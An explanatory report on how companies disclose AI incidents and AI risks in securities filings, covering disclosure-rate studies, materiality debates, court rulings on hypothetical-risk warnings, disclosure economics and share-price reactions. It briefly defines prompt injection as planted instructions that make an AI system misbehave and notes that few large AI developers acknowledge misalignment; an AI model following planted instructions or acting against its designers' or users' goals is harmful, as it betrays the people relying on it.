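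The studies also define developers differently. Chincholikar and Chawla used the AIID's developer and deployer labels. Allmendinger and colleagues followed the EU's AI Act, under which a private person using a product is not a deployer. When a Tesla crashes with its owner at the wheel, Tesla is therefore only the developer in their data, but the AIID usually lists it as both developer and deployer. The AIID lists Tesla as both in 30 of its 36 incidents in the smaller study. Tesla had warned about almost all of its incidents, so moving its crashes into the developer group probably raises the 58% considerably.

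Chatbots raise the same problem. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 845*, the record of the Gemini message, lists Google as the developer and "Gemini" as the deployer, as if the chatbot were a separate organisation. Allmendinger and colleagues treated Alphabet as the developer and nobody as the deployer, because the student was using Gemini privately.

The zero among developers is weak evidence in any case, because chance alone could easily have produced it.

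### Whether filings should cover harm to the public

Allmendinger and colleagues use their results to argue about what companies should have to report. The debate has its own vocabulary:

- **Financial materiality** is the investor's standard that US securities law uses. Harm to other people counts only if it could matter to investors, for instance through fines, lawsuits or lost sales.
- **Impact materiality** also covers harm that a company does to people or the environment, even if it never costs the company anything.
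- **Double materiality** requires companies to report on both. The European Union applies it in its rules on sustainability reporting, though none of the ten topics in its reporting standards specifically addresses AI.

Supporters of the financial standard expect serious harms to cost companies money eventually, and so to reach investors anyway. This argument has some merit. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025), which calls for more attention to AI in formal company reports, notes that impacts on people and the environment often have financial consequences.

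Allmendinger and colleagues conclude from their results that financial materiality leaves out harms for which nobody can make the company pay. Companies warned most often of system failures, less often of discrimination and privacy loss, and least often of disinformation. A system failure directly damages the company that sells the product. People who suffer discrimination or lose their privacy can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere, so the company bears some of the harm. Disinformation harms the public at large, and usually nobody in particular has a claim.

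The pattern fits, but the study measured disclosures, not costs. An incident missing from the filings may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have left the cost out. The researchers say they can't tell which, but they lean towards the first explanation.

Their example from Turkey also fits the theory poorly. The victims were identifiable businesses rather than an anonymous public, and they said they had lost revenue. Hayatsever and Erkoyun report that several announced legal action in March 2025. If such a claim succeeded, the harm could also become a financial one for the company sued.

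Filings also describe harm that AI could do to others. For 951 incidents, the company disclosed the type of risk involved, either before or after the incident. The relevant passages named other people or organisations that AI could harm for 525 of these incidents, and named only the company for 365. The company-only wording was concentrated in the repository's domain for AI safety and system failures.

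Allmendinger and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to add impact materiality to the disclosure rules. The other is to keep the investor's standard but make harm expensive for companies, so that it becomes a financial risk. For example, EU regulators can already fine very large online platforms up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

One objection to the first remedy is that SEC filings exist to protect investors, so harms that pose no financial risk don't belong in them. Laws on AI can protect the public more directly. Long reports can also bury shareholders in trivial information, which the Supreme Court has warned against.

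The researchers accept that the filings are meant to inform investors, but they argue that other rules don't make up for what the filings omit, because the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities and not to the public. They also cite work by Christensen and colleagues on US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. That is a precedent for using investors' documents to protect other people.

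Mine-safety reporting may not be a good model for AI. A mine operator can count injuries, but no agreed measure exists for damage to a country's supply of news, so companies would need a rule for deciding which social harms to report. The companies that the study cites as having fixed an AI problem also did so after pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Cruise recalled its robotaxis, Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. A public register of incidents could support that kind of pressure without changing the purpose of the 10-K.

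## How many companies mention AI risks, and how specifically

The studies by Chincholikar and Chawla and by Allmendinger and colleagues started with lists of incidents and looked for them in filings. Most research on AI disclosure starts with company documents and counts how many companies mention AI as a risk. The results can look contradictory. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of the largest US companies disclosed an AI risk in 2025. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Unmitigated?* that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk.

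### Annual reports in the United States

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) covers the largest sample, more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies. The researchers counted a company as mentioning AI risk if its Risk Factors section contained any of their search terms, such as "machine learning" or "chatbot". The share of companies that did so rose from 4% for the 2020 reporting year to 43% for 2024, with most of the increase after 2022.

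The researchers checked 385 search matches by hand, and all but two were about AI. But a sentence about AI in the Risk Factors section isn't always a warning. The researchers read 495 such sentences from 50 companies and discarded 51, about one in ten, as headings or vague remarks like "we use AI". The effect on the 43% figure is probably smaller, because most companies that mention AI do so in several sentences.

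About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the description of their business. These companies apparently see AI as a risk but not as an important part of what they do.

The Conference Board looked only at the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. In 2023, 12% of them disclosed at least one AI-related risk in their 10-K. Vien (2025), in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*, gives 58% for 2024 and notes that the definition of AI was broad enough to include robotics and automation.

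The 72% for 2025 covers reports available by 15 August of that year. The PR Newswire release *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (April 2026) puts the 2025 figure at 83%. Some companies file their annual reports in the autumn, which may explain part of the difference.

The Conference Board describes these companies as flagging AI as a "material risk". Companies present everything in the Risk Factors section as material, even a sentence that lawyers added as a precaution, so the label doesn't necessarily mean that a company has carefully judged AI to be a threat to its business.

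The 43% and 72% figures both come largely from filings made in early 2025. Company size probably explains most of the gap, since the larger sample includes small banks, mineral companies and investment funds that may have little to do with AI.

### Annual reports in the United Kingdom

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, collected 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK companies, published between 2020 and early 2026. They found passages about AI with a keyword search, then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classify them. A passage counted as a risk mention only if it presented AI as the source of a possible harm, which is a stricter test than looking for a keyword in a risk section.

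The share of UK reports with such a passage rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, close to the US figure for companies of all sizes. In the UK too, larger companies are more likely to mention AI risk. In 2025, it appeared in 68.6% of reports from the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, but in only 6.4% of those from AIM, London's market for smaller ones. AIM companies also face lighter reporting rules, so size may not fully explain the gap.

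To check the model, a person labelled 474 passages, then decided the final label wherever the two disagreed. Measured against the final labels, the model found 97% of the passages that mentioned a risk, and 82% of the passages it labelled as risks did mention one. That is accurate enough to show a fifteenfold rise, but the check was not fully independent because the person saw the model's answers before finalising the labels.

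### Public documents from around the world

Saeri and colleagues, most of them at the research group MIT FutureTech, gathered 539 documents from 200 companies, including sustainability reports, company policies and statements of AI principles as well as annual reports. The sample included the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000.

The researchers counted a company as acknowledging an AI risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. The risk had to fit one of the 24 types in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Allmendinger and colleagues also used. General statements about privacy or security didn't count unless the company linked them to AI. A language model made the first classification, and a person then reviewed the evidence for each company and risk.

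Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The figure of 62% for the top 1,000 is an estimate, because the researchers read documents from only 100 of the other 900 companies. Each of those 100 therefore stands for nine. The published percentages imply that 65 of them acknowledged no risk:

> (32 × 1 + 65 × 9) / 1,000 = 617 / 1,000 ≈ 62%

The 95% interval runs from 54% to 70%. It accounts for sampling error but not for doubts about what counts as an acknowledgement, which were considerable. When pairs of people judged whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk, their agreement ranged from moderate to good (kappa 0.43 to 0.72).

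Among the 100 largest companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination and 35 acknowledged cyberattacks or weapons. None acknowledged that AI could concentrate power, or that a race between developers could lead them to neglect safety, although a panel of 272 experts had rated both among the most severe risks. Of the 13 companies in this group that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination, but only 2 acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users.

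### Why 72% and 62% can both be right

The two figures count opposite things. If 62% of companies acknowledge no AI risk, 38% acknowledge at least one, so the numbers to compare are 72% and 38%. Here they are beside the other counts:

| Researchers | Companies | Documents | What counted | Share with a mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | US companies of all sizes | Risk Factors in 10-Ks | An AI keyword | 43% (2024 reporting year) |
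| The Conference Board | S&P 500 | 10-Ks | At least one AI-related risk | 72% (2025) |
| Jaworski and Sutton | UK listed companies | Annual reports | A possible harm attributed to AI | 41% (2025) |
| Saeri and colleagues | World's 100 largest | Public documents of many kinds | At least one of 24 AI risks | 68% (early 2026) |
| Saeri and colleagues | World's 1,000 largest | Public documents of many kinds | At least one of 24 AI risks | 38% (early 2026) |

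The worldwide share must be lower because the companies or the definitions differ, not because of the choice of documents. Saeri and colleagues read an annual report from every company and then looked for further documents, which could only add acknowledgements. They also collected their documents months after the Conference Board's cut-off, when warnings were still becoming more common. Both differences should have raised their share.

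One likely reason is location. Only 89 of the 200 companies have their headquarters in the United States, and many of the others don't file a 10-K, which requires a list of risks. If 400 of the world's 1,000 largest companies were American and 72% of them (288) acknowledged an AI risk, the worldwide total would reach 380 with only 92 of the other 600, or about 15%.

That figure seems too low. In the UK, 63% of the 2025 reports from FTSE 350 companies mentioned AI risk. British companies may not be typical, and only five were in the worldwide sample, but other large companies would have to be very different from them for location alone to explain the gap.

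Different definitions probably account for some of the difference. The Conference Board's count includes 45 companies that warned about AI projects failing to deliver or being poorly integrated, and 41 that cited changing regulation. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues likewise found that legal and competitive risks were the most common kinds in US filings. Many of these risks to a company's own business don't clearly fit any of the 24 types, which mostly describe harm that AI could do to people and society. The Conference Board would count a company whose only warning is that rivals may adopt AI faster, but Saeri and colleagues probably would not.

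### Vague and specific warnings

All these counts give a passing remark the same weight as a detailed account. Two real passages show how different warnings can be.

Meta wrote in its 10-K for 2024 that "there are significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote this as an example of general language. Almost any technology company could write the same sentence, and it doesn't explain what might go wrong.

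Intuitive Surgical, which makes surgical robots, warned in its 10-K for 2025 that employees or contractors "may input inappropriate or confidential information into an AI system". This passage, which Saeri and colleagues quote, describes who could cause the problem and how, so an investor could ask what the company does to prevent it.

A single sentence is a poor guide to how specific a whole filing is, though. Meta's 10-K for 2025 also mentions prompt injection, an attack that uses planted instructions to make an AI system misbehave.

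Jaworski and Sutton tried to measure this difference across their UK reports. Their model graded each risk passage as boilerplate (it could appear unchanged in any report), moderate (it names an area of risk) or substantive. A substantive passage had to explain how the harm could arise and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Chincholikar and Chawla use "substantive disclosure" differently, to mean T1 or T2.

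Of the 643 reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025, the grades were:

| Grade | Share of the 643 reports |
|---|---|
| Boilerplate | 11.0% |
| Moderate | 78.5% |
| Substantive | 10.4% |

The 67 substantive reports make up 4.3% of all reports published that year, up from 1.2% in 2023. That share grew only because AI risk warnings of every kind became more common. Among reports that mention AI risk, about one in ten has been substantive throughout.

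Jaworski and Sutton describe the 4.3% as the share of reports that contain substantive disclosure, but they gave each report the grade that most of its risk passages had. A report with one substantive passage and three moderate ones would therefore count as moderate, so the share with at least one substantive passage could be well above 4.3%. The human check described above didn't cover these grades, and the line between moderate and substantive is a matter of judgement.

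Still, other reviews had similar findings. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found boilerplate in every group of companies they read closely, but didn't measure how much. Partnership on AI examined financial and sustainability reports from 50 of the world's largest companies and found that the quality of their AI disclosures varied widely.

There is some evidence that investors benefit from detail. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how much of the Risk Factors section in companies' 10-Ks consisted of specifics such as names, places, dates and amounts of money. When the section was more specific, share prices reacted more strongly to the 10-K and analysts were better able to assess the company's risks.

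This is an association, and companies with important news may have more names and numbers to write about. The study also covered risk factors in general, not AI, and its measure of detail differs from Jaworski and Sutton's. The words quoted from Intuitive Surgical contain no name, date or amount, so they would score no higher than Meta's, even though they are much more informative. But a report of an actual event would usually score well, because it is hard to describe one without saying when and where it happened.

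### What the counts can say about failures

Even a detailed warning is about something that could happen. Jaworski and Sutton's invented example of a substantive passage describes a budget for bringing three AI systems into line with EU law. The passage would earn the top grade whether or not any of those systems had ever failed.

The investment firm Blackstone hints at past events in its warning. It describes criminals who impersonate its employees, including with AI, and adds that outsiders "in some past instances have gained" access to confidential data. It does not say whether AI was involved in any of those cases.

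Jaworski and Sutton used a separate label for passages about specific incidents that AI had already caused. Seven of the 9,821 reports received this label, but when the researchers read the passages, they found that only four of the reports described a real incident. Their yearly figures imply that about 1,800 of the reports warned of an AI risk.

Nobody knows how many of these companies had an incident to report, so four in 9,821 is not a disclosure rate. The search could also have missed some disclosures. The passages used to test the model included no real case of harm, so the test couldn't measure how often the model misses one. A keyword search would miss a disclosure like Zillow's, which didn't mention AI.

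As warnings spread, they become less useful for telling companies apart. In 2023, about 60 companies in the S&P 500 disclosed an AI risk, and an investor worried about AI could have started with those. In the later count, for 2025, about 415 did. The increase may reflect wider use of AI, more failures, or lawyers copying each other's wording, and the counts can't separate these. Allmendinger and colleagues found that few new warnings followed a similar incident at the same company, which suggests that failures were not the main reason.

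A missing warning is just as hard to interpret. The company may not use AI, may consider the risk too small to matter to investors, or may cover it in a general passage about software. Counting warnings is a reasonable way to track which AI risks companies disclose, but not how often their AI fails.

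## Why an incident may be left out of a filing

Chincholikar and Chawla list ordinary reasons why a company's filings might not mention an AI incident. The incident may have been too small to matter to investors, or may have had no financial or legal consequence. The company may have been only indirectly involved, or the public may already have known about the incident from another source. Their data can't distinguish between these reasons, though indirect involvement could explain at most 22 of the 300 undisclosed incidents. Testing the other explanations requires evidence from company accounts, court rulings, economic theory and share prices.

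### The same loss at Zillow and at Alphabet

Zillow wrote down $304 million when it closed its home-buying business. A loss of $300 million looks very different at Alphabet, which has more incidents in the study than any other company:

| Company and year | Annual revenue | $300 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Zillow, 2021 | $8.1 billion | 3.7% |
| Zillow, 2021, without home sales | $2.1 billion | 14% |
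| Alphabet, 2025 | $403 billion | 0.07% |

The revenue figures come from the two companies' annual reports. Alphabet takes in $300 million in less than seven hours. Alphabet would have to lose about $15 billion to lose the same share of its revenue as Zillow did.

Item 103, the rule on legal proceedings, has its own size test. A company can leave out a lawsuit that is mainly about damages if the claim is no more than 10% of its current assets (cash, and whatever it expects to turn into cash within a year). Alphabet had about $164 billion in current assets at the end of 2024, so its cutoff was about $16 billion. A lawsuit over an AI failure could seek billions of dollars from Alphabet and still be left out of the Legal Proceedings section, though it may still have to appear in the notes to the accounts.

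Immateriality could plausibly explain most of the undisclosed incidents, since five very large companies account for 254 of the 307. An offensive chatbot reply, for example, is very unlikely to cost Alphabet $15 billion.

Materiality doesn't depend on size alone, though. In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99, the SEC's staff warned companies in 1999 against treating every accounting error below 5% as immaterial. A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, or concerns a part of the business that investors expect to drive growth.

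The last of these fits the crash involving General Motors' robotaxi unit, Cruise, which mattered to investors because it cast doubt on Cruise's future revenue. Cruise reportedly paid the injured pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million, less than 0.01% of General Motors' 2023 revenue. But according to the investors' complaint, as summarised in FindLaw's copy of *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, Cruise was valued at about $30 billion in 2021, and General Motors had projected that it could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade.

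The same could be true of a much less dramatic failure in a product that a company has presented as central to its future. Chincholikar and Chawla didn't estimate what each incident cost or how important the product was, so their study can't show how many of the 300 were immaterial.

### Silence and half-truths

A company can also leave out an incident without giving investors grounds to sue, even if the incident would interest them. The main authority for this is the Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a case about fuel oil.

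Macquarie owned a business that stored No. 6 fuel oil and other liquids in large tanks. This oil typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule limiting the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining, and its shares fell by about 41%.

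Moab, an investor, sued Macquarie for securities fraud under Rule 10b-5. It argued that Item 303 of Regulation S-K required Macquarie to discuss the sulphur limit. Item 303 requires companies to describe known trends likely to materially affect their sales or income.

The Court unanimously held that breaking a disclosure rule is not enough for this kind of lawsuit. The relevant part of Rule 10b-5 forbids false statements and the omission of facts needed to keep other statements from being misleading, so an investor must point to something the company said. Investors can sue over a half-truth, which is a true statement that leaves out something critical, but not over a pure omission, which is complete silence on a subject. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert.

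Leaving out an incident can still be unlawful. The SEC can enforce its own rules, including Item 303, and investors have a separate right to sue if a company omits required facts from a registration statement, the document it files when it offers securities to the public. But when no rule requires a company to report an incident, the ruling gives a cautious lawyer a reason to say nothing about it rather than describe it incompletely.

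The study found no passage about the same technology or the same harm for the 22 incidents in T4, so these are the closest to silence by the company. For the 278 incidents in T3, the company did say something related. The Court expressly left open the question of when a statement becomes a misleading half-truth.

### Calling a risk hypothetical after it has happened

Lower courts had already considered warnings about risks that had come true. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.*, in which shareholders sued over the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

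An academic used a personality quiz to collect data on more than 30 million Facebook users, most of whom had not agreed to it. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, used the data in election campaigns. According to the shareholders, Facebook's employees raised concerns about the firm in September 2015. In February 2017, Facebook warned in its annual report that improper access to user data "could" harm its business and reputation.

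The district court dismissed the claims about these warnings, but the appeals court revived most of them. It reasoned that, if the allegations were true, the warnings were misleading because they presented a risk as purely hypothetical when it had already occurred, even if Facebook didn't yet know how badly its business would suffer. The court did not hold that Facebook had to report the misuse.

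The judges relied on their own 2021 ruling about Alphabet, which had discovered a software bug that exposed users' personal data. Alphabet then filed two quarterly reports stating that its risk factors had not materially changed. The court held that investors had plausibly alleged these reports were misleading.

Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume the allegations are true and decide only whether a case can continue. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must also prove that the missing fact was material, that the company intended to deceive or was reckless, and that the deception caused their losses.

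One judge, Patrick Bumatay, disagreed about the risk factors, saying that Facebook's warnings did not imply that it had been free of serious breaches. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group that supported Facebook, similarly argues that risk factors are about the future and that reasonable investors don't read them as statements about the past. This is a fair description of how most risk factors are written. It is less convincing when the company knows that an event it calls possible has already happened, because a reader who is told that something "could" happen may well assume that it hasn't.

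Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which agreed to decide whether a risk disclosure is misleading if it leaves out a past event that poses no known risk of further harm to the business (Dorsey's *Supreme Court Update*, 2024). The Court then dismissed the case in a single sentence (*Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank*, 2024). The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands, but other appeals courts don't have to follow it. The Ninth Circuit has since revived similar claims against a maker of pop-culture collectibles, whose risk factors allegedly described inventory and computer problems as future possibilities (Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Partially Revives Putative Class Action*).

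The SEC has taken the same position in three settlements:

- **Altaba, formerly Yahoo:** The SEC (2018) found that Yahoo learned within days that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts in December 2014. For about two years its filings mentioned only the risk of data breaches. Altaba paid $35 million.
- **Facebook:** The company paid $100 million over the Cambridge Analytica warnings. In the SEC's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019), the regulator states that companies must not keep describing a risk as hypothetical when it has in fact happened.
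- **Pearson:** The SEC (2021) found that this educational publisher had described a data privacy incident as a hypothetical risk in a 2019 report, although thieves had taken millions of student records the year before. Pearson paid $1 million.

None of the three companies admitted or denied the SEC's findings or allegations. The Yahoo and Pearson cases also suggest that an incident may be left out because the people who write the filings don't hear about it. Yahoo didn't tell its auditors or outside lawyers about the breach. Pearson had no adequate procedure for informing the people who decided what to disclose.

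### What these cases mean for generic AI warnings

A warning counts as misleading only if it is about the thing that happened. The Ninth Circuit also upheld the dismissal of claims about two of Facebook's other warnings, on security breaches and on whether the public would find its products trustworthy, because they did not relate to Cambridge Analytica's misuse of data. In 194 of the 278 T3 incidents, the company's language matched only the technology or only the harm, so many of those warnings would probably not count as misleading.

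The question is more likely to arise for the 84 close matches. Even in those cases, investors would have to show that the company knew about the incident when it filed the warning, presented the risk as purely hypothetical, and left out something material. The study didn't code any of this. It didn't check whether companies wrote "could" or "have in the past", and it included passages published soon after an incident as well as passages published almost a year later.

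A known problem doesn't always make a statement about the future misleading, either. Twitter knew that a software bug affected one of its advertising products but didn't disclose the impact. The Ninth Circuit sided with Twitter in 2022, in a ruling it later cited in the Facebook case, because the company had told investors that the product would improve gradually and was "not there yet".

Leaving a fact out of a filing also doesn't mislead investors if they already know it from the news. Almost every incident in the AIID comes from published reports, so this could apply to many of the 300. But the Ninth Circuit set a fairly high bar for how widely known a fact must be. *The Guardian* had reported on Cambridge Analytica's data in 2015, well before Facebook's annual report, and the court still didn't consider the misconduct widely enough known, partly because Facebook had answered that it was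 investigating. A local news story about a faulty camera might do little to show that investors already knew about it.

### Lawsuits over AI

Investors have begun to use these arguments against companies that sell or promote AI. Law360 (2025) counted 34 AI-related securities class actions from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2025. Judges had ruled on requests to dismiss nine of them, and those nine were no more likely than other securities suits to go forward.

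Most of the best-known rulings concern companies' boasts about AI rather than their warnings. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) discusses three of these rulings, including ones involving GitLab and Tesla. A court dismissed claims against GitLab, a software company, partly because it had phrased its optimism about AI as opinion, with words like "we believe". In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of claims that Tesla had exaggerated its self-driving technology. The court found that fraudulent intent was less likely because Tesla had warned investors that the technology was highly complex and still changing. A general warning can therefore protect a company as well as expose it to legal claims.

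The third case, Cruise, shows how a half-truth about an AI incident can lead to a lawsuit. Investors allege that Cruise told the press its car had stopped after hitting a pedestrian, but left out that it then started again and dragged her. Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Must Battle Investors' Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the judge found it plausible that Cruise and its co-founder had done this intentionally "to cover up the truth". Cruise made these statements to journalists, not in a filing, but the lawsuit also covers earlier statements about what the technology could do, including some that executives made to investors. General Motors' lawyers, Paul Weiss (2026), point out that the judge rejected many of the claims against the parent company. In June 2026, the General Motors investors were still asking the court to let them sue as a class (Kim, *GM Investors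 Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit*, 2026).

Pao and colleagues expect the Cruise ruling to lead companies to describe their AI less precisely, because the judge dismissed most claims about the phrase "fully driverless" but let some claims about "Level 4" autonomy, an engineering standard, go ahead. But the judge's stated reason for the dismissals was narrower: General Motors had repeatedly explained that "driverless" meant there was no driver in the car, not that the car never got remote help from a human.

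Some investors have also made the hypothetical-risk argument about AI itself. The consultancy Secretariat's *Trends in AI Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) describes several suits alleging that companies gave only boilerplate warnings about AI after problems had appeared. One suit alleges that the owner of an advertising platform promoted it as a smooth upgrade without disclosing serious problems with its launch. The suits are more about products that disappointed customers than about AI that injured or misled the public.

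### Why silence should give companies away

Economists have studied what companies would choose to disclose if no law required it. In separate classic papers from 1981, Grossman and Milgrom showed that companies with bad news should end up disclosing it, because investors will otherwise assume the worst.

Suppose four lenders each use an AI tool to score loan applications. Each has tested its tool and knows how well it works, but investors don't. A share in each lender is really worth one of these amounts:

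| Lender | Condition of its AI tool | True value of a share |
|---|---|---|
| A | No failures | $100 |
| B | Minor failures | $90 |
| C | Serious failures | $80 |
| D | Disastrous failures | $70 |

If all four say nothing, investors can't tell them apart and pay the average, $85. Lender A gains by publishing its test results, and so does B, whose shares are worth $90. Investors then know that any silent lender is C or D, so they pay $75. C's shares are worth more than that, so C publishes too. Investors then know that the only silent lender is D. Economists call this process unravelling.

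The argument depends on strong assumptions: that companies can't lie, that disclosure costs nothing, and that investors know each company has the information. Two later papers showed what happens when the last two assumptions fail.

Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure, such as giving useful information to competitors. For an AI failure, the cost might also include helping people who want to sue. If publishing costs the equivalent of $12 a share, lender A still does better by publishing, with $88 instead of $85. But B would get only $78. If B, C and D all stay silent, investors pay the average value of their shares, $80, and none of the three can do better by publishing. The unravelling stops after one step, so investors can't tell whether a silent lender had a minor failure or a disaster.

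Dye (1985) considered investors who aren't sure that the company knows anything. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lender has never tested its tool and so has nothing to publish. Lenders A and B still publish if they have results. C and D can now hide among the lenders that don't know. The price of a silent lender's shares is the average over everyone who might be silent:

> (0.5 × $85 + 0.25 × $75) / 0.75 ≈ $81.67

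The first term is for lenders without results, whose shares are worth $85 on average. The second is for lenders that have bad results and keep quiet. Since $81.67 is more than $80, even C prefers to keep quiet.

Dye's version seems particularly relevant to AI because a company may not know that its system treats some customers unfairly until an outsider investigates, and investors have little way of telling whether it has checked. Unravelling also needs a company with good news to disclose it first. Lender A can do this by publishing a clean test of its single tool, but Alphabet has so many AI products that it could hardly promise investors that none had failed that year.

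These models only partly fit the study's incidents, because they concern information that investors don't have, and journalists had already reported most of the incidents. The cause, the number of people affected and the likely cost usually remain private, and a filing could add these details. The models also describe voluntary disclosure, while securities law makes some disclosures compulsory. A 2.3% disclosure rate is consistent with costly disclosure and with uncertainty about what companies know, but it is equally consistent with incidents too small to mention.

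### Whether companies are only late

Companies might also delay disclosing bad news. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) looked for signs of this in share prices. They reasoned that if managers let good news leak early but hold back bad news, investors will have guessed most of the good news before a company announces it, and the bad news will come as a larger shock. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to bad news than to good in both dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts, and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news.

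This evidence is indirect, since nobody observed managers holding anything back. Investors might react more strongly to bad news for other reasons, for instance because it makes them doubt the management.

The study tested for late disclosure of AI incidents more directly by searching filings over longer periods, and it found no further disclosures after the first year. Delays of up to two years therefore explain little of the omission, at least for incidents old enough to have two years of filings.

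Some delays are longer. According to Shearman's *SEC Issues $35 Million Fine For Alleged Failure To Disclose Data Breach*, Yahoo disclosed its December 2014 breach in September 2016. Of the 12-, 18- and 24-month search windows, only the 24-month one would have caught that disclosure. Facebook learned of the data misuse in 2015 and disclosed it in March 2018, too late for any of the study's windows.

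### Share prices after AI incidents

Share prices offer a way to test whether investors cared about an incident. Researchers usually compare the share's actual return over a few days with the return they would have expected from movements in the wider market:

> abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a share falls 3% when the market's movement would predict a 1% fall, the abnormal return is −2%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

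In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents at US banks and financial firms. The wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. Firms with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than firms without them.

The study covers five firms, so one large fall could account for most of the average. If each firm counted equally and four lost 3% each, the fifth would need to lose about 93% to bring the average to 21%. Shares in firms that were already in financial trouble might also have fallen sharply for reasons unrelated to AI. The result shows that shares fell steeply around some AI incidents, but the 21% average is not a reliable guide to the fall after a typical one.

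Share prices mostly fell less in the legal cases above, though these figures are simple price changes, not abnormal returns. Yahoo's shares fell 3% when it disclosed its breach, a loss of nearly $1.3 billion, and the buyer of its main business cut the price by $350 million. Facebook's shares fell almost 7% on the first trading day after the Cambridge Analytica news and nearly 18% within a week. Investors in General Motors attribute falls of about 2.3%, 4.8% and just over 3% to three announcements about Cruise in October and November 2023. But it is hard to isolate an incident's effect on the share price. On the first of those days, General Motors also published its quarterly results and withdrew its profit forecast because of a strike.

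According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias* that share prices react less to incidents whose AI risks the company had already disclosed. The warning may have prepared investors, in which case even general risk language may have some value. But companies that warn about AI may also differ from the rest. If they are larger, for example, the same incident would move their share price less with or without a warning.

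### What prices could reveal about the 300 incidents

Nobody has published the abnormal returns for the 300 undisclosed incidents as a group. They would be most useful where the share price moved a lot. If a company's shares fell sharply on the news of an incident, with no other news that day, immateriality would be a weak explanation for leaving the incident out of its filings. The company might still have had no duty to report it, or the press might already have told investors all there was to know.

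The absence of a reaction would be harder to interpret, because the companies are so large. Suppose a share's abnormal return normally varies by 1.5% from day to day (its standard deviation). A fall after one incident would have to reach about 3% to stand out from this noise. For a company worth $3 trillion, that is about $90 billion. Averaging over all 300 incidents would help a great deal:

> 1.96 × 1.5% / √300 ≈ 0.17%

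But 0.17% of $3 trillion is still about $5 billion per incident. An average reaction of zero would rule out very large typical losses, but a typical loss of $300 million would be too small to detect. The true detection limit would be higher, since several incidents at one company can fall close together.

Smaller companies would make a better test, but the sample contains few of them. One is SoundThinking, which makes a gunshot-detection system and accounts for four of the incidents. A 3% fall in its share price amounts to millions of dollars rather than billions.

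Researchers would also need the day investors first heard of each incident, which the AIID's incident dates often don't show. Matching each incident to its first news report would take some work, but the database already links to the articles.

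## Reporting rules for cybersecurity and AI incidents

Cybersecurity disclosure is the closest test of what a reporting rule for AI incidents might achieve. A data breach, like an AI failure, can harm customers badly while barely affecting profits, and a company may need months to find out how bad the harm was. The SEC published staff guidance on cyber disclosure in 2011 and adopted a reporting rule in 2023, and researchers have studied what companies disclosed at each stage.

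### Attacks that companies did not disclose

In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne summarise their study of cyberattacks on listed companies between 2010 and 2015. They compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld until somebody outside discovered them. Share prices fell much further in the second group:

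| How investors learned of the attack | Average fall in three days | Average fall in a month |
|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed it immediately | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| Outsiders discovered it | 1.5% | 3.56% |

The researchers conclude that companies tended not to disclose the more severe attacks. Share prices alone don't prove this, because investors may also punish a company for keeping quiet. But the companies' own damage estimates gave the same result, as did an index based on the type of data, the number of records stolen and the source of the breach.

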